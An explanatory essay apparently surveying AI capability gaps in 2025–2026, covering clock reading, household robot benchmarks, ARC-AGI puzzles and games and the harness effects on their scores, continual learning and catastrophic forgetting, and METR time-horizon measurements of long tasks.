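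People's 90.1% accuracy on ClockBench falls slightly short of "nearly every time", so not every miss is an elementary error. The size of the models' mistakes is better evidence of elementary error. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors were between one and three hours. A minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute, so a three-minute error misjudges its position by 18 degrees. A likely explanation for errors of hours is confusing the hands. A viewer who swaps the hands at three o'clock will read 12:15.

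Stanford HAI also describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues that supports this. They trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but not on photographs of real clocks or on dials with unusual features, so the extra examples evidently didn't teach them to read clocks in general. Models that confused the two hands also got worse at judging which way a hand pointed.

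### The 12% figure for household robots

Moravec ranked perception and movement lowest among the abilities of the computers of his day, and little seems to have changed, judging by one widely repeated figure. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that robots succeed at "only 12% of real household tasks like folding clothing or washing dishes."

eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the AI Index's 12% figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark based on 1,000 household activities, where the top team completed 12.4% of tasks in full. The benchmark runs in a simulator, not in real homes. The AI Index compares the 12% with a score of 89.4% on RLBench, another robot benchmark, and presents the difference as one between the laboratory and the home, but both benchmarks are simulated.

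The length of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. A household activity has many steps, and the robot must get all of them right to succeed fully. A robot that did each of twenty steps correctly 90% of the time would finish the whole activity only 12% of the time, though anyone watching a single step would think it far more capable.

The scoring is lenient in other ways. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives the example of cooking bacon, one of the BEHAVIOR-1K activities. An episode counts as a success as soon as the simulator detects that the goal is met. Bacon counts as cooked if it has ever been hot enough, so the robot can burn it or leave the stove on and still succeed. The 12% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a robot would succeed in an unfamiliar home, where the true figure could well be lower.

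Outside the home, some robots already do useful work. Rivière and Denain reviewed the state of robotics for Epoch AI and found that companies have deployed robots commercially for navigation, including food delivery, but not for most industrial and household tasks. Self-driving cars are the largest case. Waymo's were making about 450,000 trips a week in late 2025, according to Stanford HAI. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 8 injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 198 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Driving depends on sight and movement, so this record does not fit easily with a simple reading of Moravec's paradox. But a car never has to pick anything up, and Waymo staff can step in remotely.

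### A language model in control of a robot

Until recently, most work on general-purpose robots used vision-language-action models, single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. These models have far less training data than language models, because each example requires a real robot or a detailed simulation.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) tests a different approach, in which a general language model controls the robot. The researchers ran Astra on twelve simulated benchmarks without changing its weights. Before each test, Astra studied recordings of successful attempts, where the benchmark supplied them, and wrote notes and small programs for its own use. The researchers also let it take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

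On RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, a vision-language-action model called π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time, even after training on the benchmark. Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time without the recordings and about 30% with them. With ten times as many steps, it succeeded 81.9% of the time, because it often noticed a failed grasp and tried again. It succeeded more than 95% of the time on several easier benchmarks. BEHAVIOR, the source of the 12% figure, was still one of its two worst benchmarks.

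These scores come from favourable conditions. Few households can supply recordings of a robot doing the chore correctly, and extra attempts do no harm in a simulator. The researchers also tested Astra on eight real robots, giving it no recordings, only written information about the robot and sometimes the task. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, folded cloth in two of four, and succeeded in 9 of 23 navigation and search trials. It failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts. Most adults would expect to succeed at all these tasks, so the failures look elementary. But nobody tested people with the same arms and cameras, and a person operating a robot's gripper remotely might find the plug difficult too.

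In one of the real trials, Astra used active observation to put a flower into a vase. The vase's mouth was out of view of the camera on the arm holding the flower, so Astra moved the robot's other arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. The attempt failed on a robot with only one arm. A robot's body lets a model get a better image, which it can't do with a still picture, and Astra can evidently use this ability. A single success doesn't show how reliably it does so.

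Astra also made a mistake much like those of the coding agents. In a simulated task of hanging mugs on pegs, it assumed a mug was hanging when the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, without checking that the peg went through the handle. The mug ended up on the table. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in navigation. Astra was good at matching landmarks to instructions and looking for missing information, but it sometimes reached the destination without completing the task in a way that the test accepted.

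The same machine that produces text faster than anyone can type is very slow at controlling a robot. On RoboDojo, the standard step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, for which Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computing. A simulator normally pauses during the computing, but the physical world does not. On a humanoid robot, a single attempt to pick something up and drop it took over an hour, about 90% of it spent computing.

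The researchers therefore built a simulated flat in which time keeps running, and gave Astra ordinary requests but no recordings to study. They describe only a handful of episodes and report no success rate. While putting away groceries, Astra opened the refrigerator for the milk and left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It kept pushing a tap handle that it should have turned, until the sink overflowed. While frying an egg, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but took about 90 seconds to do it, and by then the egg had charred.

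## Learning a new task and keeping what was learned

A person who pushes a tap handle and floods the sink soon learns that the handle turns, and still remembers this a month later. This requires learning from a little experience and retaining what was learned. The best models became far better at learning from a little experience during 2026, but models in everyday use still mostly lack the ability to retain what they learn.

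### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that performance on a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can train a system on more examples, or write the solution into the program themselves. A tic-tac-toe program that never loses has perfect skill, but it learned nothing, and its programmer did the thinking. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task, the core of his formula is

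difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. The difficulty of generalising is the part of the solution that the practice examples don't supply, so it is zero if the final test only repeats them. The full formula averages this ratio over a stated range of tasks, weighting some tasks more than others.

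If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs four times as much information, that system scores a quarter as high. By this standard, the small model that learned the 15 puzzle from a million solved boards was a very inefficient learner, even though it solved nearly every scrambled board.

Chollet measures all these quantities by the length of the shortest computer programs that would do the job. No general method can find those programs, so nobody can calculate an exact score. The formula is more useful as a guide to building tests. A fair test gives people and machines similar starting knowledge, allows little practice, and uses tasks new to both.

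*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. That seems right. A surgeon's patients care about her skill, not how many operations she needed to acquire it. Efficiency matters most when the task is new, and new tasks are where general intelligence differs from a large collection of skills.

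### A puzzle with coloured grids

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one of the public puzzles, the first grid is three squares by three, with some squares coloured and the rest black, and the second is nine by nine. The large grid divides into nine blocks, one for each square of the small grid. A block contains a copy of the whole small grid if its matching square is coloured, and is black otherwise. If a new small grid has six coloured squares, the answer has six copies of it, with 6 × 6 = 36 coloured squares. The solver has to notice that the small grid is both the pattern to copy and the map of where the copies go.

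The puzzles rely on ideas small children have, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. In the formula's terms, this keeps priors and experience low for everyone.

In 2020, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first public contest by solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Training language models on more text helped little. Scores rose with models that reason before they answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

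In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a set of harder puzzles of the same kind that often require several rules at once. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts. Failing one of these puzzles is therefore not an elementary error, but frontier models still did far worse than people, scoring under 5%. The gap then closed quickly, with reported scores rising from 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

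It is uncertain how much of that rise reflects better learning. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with software, and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles would cover most of the rules that a test might use, so the skill would come from the training data rather than from better learning. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity helped.

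### A game without instructions

The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaced puzzles with small video games. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has a few buttons and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

The first level of one game, code-named ls20, shows a maze, a gauge and some symbols. Nobody tells the player what the buttons do or how to win. Pressing a direction button moves a block through the maze, and bumping into things shows which colours are walls. Stepping on a certain tile changes a symbol elsewhere on the screen. The player has to notice the change, work out that the symbol must match the one at the exit, and then go to the exit. A program that presses buttons at random wins this level once in 355 tries. Later levels have to be much harder to win by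 luck, and they combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

Ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished it by the number of moves they used and takes roughly the middle one as the human baseline. If the baseline is *h* moves and a model needs *a* moves, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

A model that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. The score depends on the number of moves, not the amount of thinking, because each move is a piece of experience.

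The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it counts a game as solvable if at least two of its ten players finish every level. Six or more finished many of the games. The baseline also leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48%. So a model that scores 50% may already play about as well as an ordinary person. Failing to finish a game isn't an elementary error, but a score near zero is far below the human average.

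### Half a percent in March, 99.9% in September

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in a July 2025 preview of the games, more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games, most of them successfully, and the best AI entry scored 12.58%. That entry was a small network built for the contest. The full benchmark had harder hidden games, and the foundation tested general models with no special preparation. The table shows their results on hidden games.

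| | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two rows show the same model on the same day. They differ mainly in what the model could remember between moves.

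OpenAI had looked into this difference in July, after the poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the easier public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

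ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every developer's models alike and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own tools for managing memory, which for Astra means keeping its private reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level with the adapter, even with private reasoning turned off, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, it did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), perhaps because a model without private reasoning puts more of its reasoning into the notes.

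In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web rightly points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. But the headline overstates the harness's role. The adapter returns the model's own thoughts to it and supplies no ideas about the game. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, even though its games were easier.

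Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports a complaint that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions changes to memory but none to instructions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet had said in July that he does not consider harnesses made for the benchmark legitimate, but that he accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports them and their cost.

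The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models and for measuring how well it performs when it has to choose what to write down. The 99.9% score is better for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could also remember their plans between moves. With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person does, although it had expected models to need many more moves than people even once they could solve the games.

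People are still much cheaper than Astra. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize does not consider Astra's score proof of general intelligence.

### Scores on the public games, and a newer result

Scores on the 25 public games are much weaker evidence. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, to show that a high score there can mean little. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. ARC Prize has not certified the 99.95% score, so it shows at most that better software around Opus 5 can help a great deal.

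A more recent result comes from the foundation's contest for small systems, which must play hidden games on a single graphics processor, without internet access, within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 with an open model. The first prize-winning entry had scored 1.21.

Banwait attributes the improvement mainly to perception. Models usually receive each screen as a list of 4,096 numbers, in which two vertically adjacent cells are 64 places apart. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of ls20 in several forms. With only the numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. When it also had a description of the layout and could run code, it needed 6. He puts the human baseline at about 10 moves.

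These are single trials on one easy level, and other evidence suggests that perception is only part of the problem. The foundation tested a harness built with knowledge of some public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, with the screen in its usual format, but left it at 0% on another. Banwait's system scored 59.4% on the public games without the automatic description of the layout and 63.5% with it, a small gain from addressing what he considers the main obstacle. His software reliably measured shapes and positions in unfamiliar games, but its guesses about what each object was for were right only 6% to 50% of the time, so a player still has to find that out by trying things.

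### How many words a learner needs

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gains inside the game. Chollet's formula also counts what the player knew beforehand, which for a language model includes the results of an enormous amount of training.

According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. But the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example are about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times a child's total.

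The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, measures how much a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, drawn partly from children's books and speech to children. Some tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", to check whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

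In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt and colleagues reported that the best entries, which used an improved network design, outscored some models trained on vastly more text. Training models on simple text before harder text mostly didn't help. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computing power tended to score higher. That complicates the comparison with children, because an entrant could run the same 100 million words through a network many times, while a child hears most sentences once. Margondai and colleagues conclude from the contest's reports that even systems designed for small amounts of data rarely match models trained on large amounts. Learning grammar seems to take far less text than learning the wide range of facts people expect a chatbot to know.

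This breadth is also a reason to interpret the ratio of words cautiously. Much of a model's training text goes toward abilities that a thirteen-year-old doesn't have, such as discussing contract law in Korean.

Another objection is that children learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerves, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in all. That is almost 20 times the 60 terabytes of text in the earlier example. But most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and the nervous system discards nearly all of it. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well, so sight can't be essential for language, though they still learn from touch, sound and other people. The BabyLM organisers added a category for models that learn from pictures and text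 together, and in 2024 no entry beat the comparison models they supplied. This may show only that nobody has yet found a good way to combine the two.

Evolution also supplies information. The human genome holds at most 750 megabytes (3 billion letters at 2 bits each), and Chollet regards evolution as a slow way to pass on knowledge. As Erdil argued, though, evolution passes on the design of the learner, and a good design can be extremely valuable. The comparison with children therefore shows that a brain can learn language from far fewer words than today's models use, but not how to build a network that can do the same.

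This contrasts with Astra's performance in the games. Training changes a model's weights slowly and needs a huge number of examples. Once trained, a model can learn the rules of a new game from a few dozen moves in its context window, but only temporarily.

### How new training erases old skills

After Astra has played all 55 games, its weights are the same as before the first. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores models on a range of human abilities, gives GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Further training on the data a model encounters in use could help it retain new information, but can also destroy what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

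A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can show how this happens. It receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs *ax* + *by*. In task A, *x* and *y* are both 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the right answer is 3.

Training on task A has left both weights at 1, so the network correctly answers 1 + 1 = 2. Now it trains only on task B. Because *y* is 0 in this task, the network's answer equals *a*, and training changes only *a*. If each step corrects half of the remaining error, the weights change as follows.

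| Steps on task B | *a* | *b* | Answer to B (should be 3) | Answer to A (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Many | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The network has learned B and lost A. It could have done both, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would give the right answer to each. But training on B never changes *b*, and nothing in B's examples indicates that *a* was also needed for A.

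Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, using a small network that learned addition. They taught it sums that included a 1, then sums that included a 2, and as it learned the second set it stopped answering the first correctly. A child who learns the two-times table doesn't forget how to add 1. Language models have billions of weights, but each weight contributes to many skills, so changing a weight to improve one skill can harm others.

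### Ways to keep what was learned

The simplest remedy is replay, or mixing old examples with new ones. If the two-weight network alternates between A and B, its weights move towards 3 and −1, and it learns both. Developers can use replay when they train a new version of a model, if they still have the old data. But training a new version is a slow and expensive way to retain one user's recent corrections.

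Another approach protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing each weight in proportion to its importance for the old task. This worked well on several tasks learned in sequence, but the penalty can also limit how well the network learns a new task. In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally for A, and a moderate penalty would stop *a* at 2. The network would forget less of A than before but also learn less of B, answering 3 instead of 2 for A and 2 instead of 3 for B.

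More recent work tries to change only the weights that nothing else depends on. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), used a network with a large pool of memory slots, of which each piece of text activates only a few. When they taught it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. After ordinary training on the new facts, the model's score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. Training a small adapter instead reduced the fall to 71%. Updating only the selected slots reduced it to 11%, and the model still learned the new facts about equally well. These are very good results for isolated facts, but a skill such as negotiating or editing may not fit into a few slots.

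A model can also help prepare its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write notes on what followed from it, and train on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers when the passage was no longer available. Accuracy rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% for training on the passage alone. The model still gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on more of them.

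Nested learning changes the design of the network itself. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, describes a model as a set of nested learners that update at different speeds. An ordinary language model has a context that changes with every token and weights that stay fixed, with nothing in between. The paper's experimental model, Hope, adds parts that update at intermediate speeds, so that passing details affect only the fast parts and lasting patterns can reach the slow ones. Hope predicted text somewhat better than ordinary transformers of similar size and was better at finding details in long texts. However, it had at most about a billion weights, and the tests were far shorter than a job.

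Most products avoid catastrophic forgetting by leaving the model's weights unchanged and storing experience in searchable notes, which users can read and correct. This works fairly well. In the robot experiments, the notes and programs that Astra made from recordings roughly doubled its success on tabletop tasks. Compaction is a form of the same remedy, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much the choice of what to keep can matter. But notes help only if the model writes down the right thing, finds it later and applies it. Some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is also hard to put into words and takes practice to learn.

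### Whether useful work needs continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that this gap is the main thing holding models back at work. His essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, draws on more than a hundred hours of trying to use language models for jobs such as editing transcripts and choosing clips. He thought the models did these jobs passably on the first attempt but then stayed at that level. An employee might start no better, but after six months of corrections would know what Patel liked, which mistakes to avoid and which shortcuts worked. Patel believes people are valuable at work mostly because they can learn in this way, and less because of their raw intelligence.

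Patel argues that rewriting a model's prompt after each failure is much like teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. A student plays until the first mistake and then has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play the piece. However good the notes become, no student will play it well.

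Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, had taken the opposite view on his podcast. They thought that existing methods could automate most office work within about five years even if progress in algorithms stopped, because companies could collect enough examples of each job and train models on them. On this argument, models could do the work, but by the method that Chollet calls buying skill. That method is better suited to tasks that thousands of people do in the same way than to the peculiarities of one office, which may provide only a few examples and may change by the following month.

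Another reply is that a long enough context, with good notes, may be all the continual learning that most jobs need. Patel granted that this could work for programming, where the important information is already text, but he thought summaries would lose the small lessons of a long working session. The results of 2026 strengthen the reply. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves greatly improved its play, and Astra learned unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do. The saxophone comparison fits such a system less well, because the same "student" now continues with most of its thoughts intact. But a game lasts at most a few hundred moves per level and always has the same rules, while a job lasts years. Nobody has shown that notes can accumulate for that long without becoming contradictory or too long to use.

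Patel expected the problem to be solved eventually, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system could learn an office job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected large consequences once one could, because copies of one model could do different jobs across the economy and share what each had learned, which human employees can't do.

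## Long tasks and mistakes that go unnoticed

Like the robots' household activities, many long jobs fail if a single step goes wrong. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that they all succeed is

*p*ⁿ

If *p* is 99%, a task of 100 steps succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. If *p* is 99.9%, a task of 1,000 steps also succeeds 37% of the time. Both tasks have one error on average, and the chance that a long task like this has no errors is about 1/*e*, or 37%.

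Under this formula, a small difference in accuracy per step makes a large difference in how long a task a model can complete. At 99% per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point. Akshit Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They also found that errors are not independent, because a model was more likely to make a mistake when its context window contained its own earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before each step mostly avoided this.

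### How correcting errors changes the odds

People notice and repair many of their errors, so *p*ⁿ underestimates their chance of completing a long task. Suppose a worker gets 1% of steps wrong but immediately catches and fixes nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%.

Tests along the way can help even more. Suppose the worker divides the 100 steps into ten blocks of ten, runs a perfectly reliable test after each block, and repeats any block that fails. Each attempt at a block succeeds 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, so the worker always finishes eventually, after about 111 steps on average. A longer task takes more steps but is no less likely to succeed. In long tasks, noticing errors can therefore matter more than making fewer of them.

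### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR measures how well models handle long tasks. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time, and finds the task length at which the predicted rate is 50% or 80%.

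A 50% time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The people in METR's tests start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. An experienced colleague might need much less time.

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the figure also doesn't mean that each two-hour task has an even chance of success.

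### The gap between 50% and 80%

A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and the ratio of the two depends on how failures build up. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves over each further stretch of length *h*, just as a radioactive material decays:

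success rate at length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives

*t*/*h* = log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32

So a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 39 minutes at 80%. Its 99% horizon would be log₂(1/0.99), or about 1/69, of its 50% horizon, which is less than two minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

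Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. But it did not fit people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours. The correct prediction is about 0.4%, because the success rate would halve every hour and a half, or eight times in 12 hours. This makes the contrast with people much stronger.

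In February 2026 Ord dropped the constant rate for models too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a newer analysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

success rate at length *t* = e^(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

The number λ stretches the curve, and *k* sets its shape. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people.

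*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reaches a similar result using only the ratio. It reports about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 onwards, and 0.04 for people. The table compares these figures with METR's estimates for three models.

| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
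| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |
| People | – | – | 0.04 |

Mythos Preview fits the pattern, but Opus 4.5 has a ratio less than half the usual 0.2, so Ord had expected its *k* to be close to the human value. Its estimated *k* was instead similar to those of other models, which puzzled him, and he suspects noise.

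The estimates are noisy. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the 50% horizon rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the table gives only an upper limit for Mythos Preview's ratio.

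Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for models as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can move its 80% horizon a long way. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within it, which may partly explain the model's odd ratio.

### What the ratio can and cannot reveal

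For the same 50% horizon, a lower ratio means worse results on short tasks and better results on very long ones. If a person with a ratio of 0.04 and a model with a ratio of 0.2 both have a 50% horizon of ten hours, the person reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 24 minutes, while the model reaches it on tasks of up to two hours. The person does better on tasks much longer than ten hours. Ord also points out that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which by itself would make success fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

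Mineault and colleagues think the difference arises because people learn during a task, notice when something is wrong and change their approach. Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio stayed near 0.2. The researchers conclude that models make fewer errors per step but failures still build up over a long task in the same way.

The ratio is not enough to support that conclusion. The worker who catches nine errors out of ten still has a constant failure rate, but it is ten times lower. Both horizons become ten times longer, so their ratio stays at 0.32. A model could therefore have become much better at catching its errors without any change in the ratio. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability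 to adapt to mistakes.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, raises a more basic problem, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote. The curve compares different tasks, so it can't show what happens as a model works through one of them. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but a model's half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the others. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at 41 minutes and to 50% at 3 hours 14 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.21, about what Mineault and colleagues found, even though this model never corrects its mistakes.

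Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If failures happened at random, a model would often succeed on one run and fail on the next. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that a model's runs on a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task. He finds no sign that the rate falls, and evidence that it rises for five frontier models in METR's older data.

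This result depends on several assumptions that METR's data cannot test, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics. He also offers another explanation, that human time may be only a loose guide to how hard a task is for a model. This fits well with GPT-5 always solving some tasks and never solving others of the same length. METR's curve indicates which tasks a model can complete, but it cannot show whether the model recovers from mistakes as people do. This negative part of Zhao's argument is stronger, because it needs only the example of mixed tasks.

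### A chess app with impossible positions

Mineault and colleagues also describe a failure that is easier to interpret. They asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each of which the player can win in one move. None of the models could reliably build the page from one request.

The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with pieces that the user can drag. The most common problem was invalid positions on the board. In one, it was White's turn to move while the black king was in check. That can't happen in a real game, because Black must get out of check before White moves again.

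The page had loaded a chess library, ordinary software that can check whether a position is legal. A few more lines of code would have caught the error, but the models didn't write them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, could also run programs and look at the results, but even after several failures, the model in it still wrote positions from memory instead of checking them with the library.

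Mineault and colleagues think the model lacked metacognition here, the psychologists' term for monitoring one's own thinking. They attribute such gaps to a lack of training data about how people think. They believe a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least check that the page served its purpose. However, they tested no novices, and someone who didn't play chess might miss an illegal position. They also give no success rates, and say that newer models may have overcome this particular failure. The example still shows that a model can fail to look for an error even when it has the knowledge and tools to find it.

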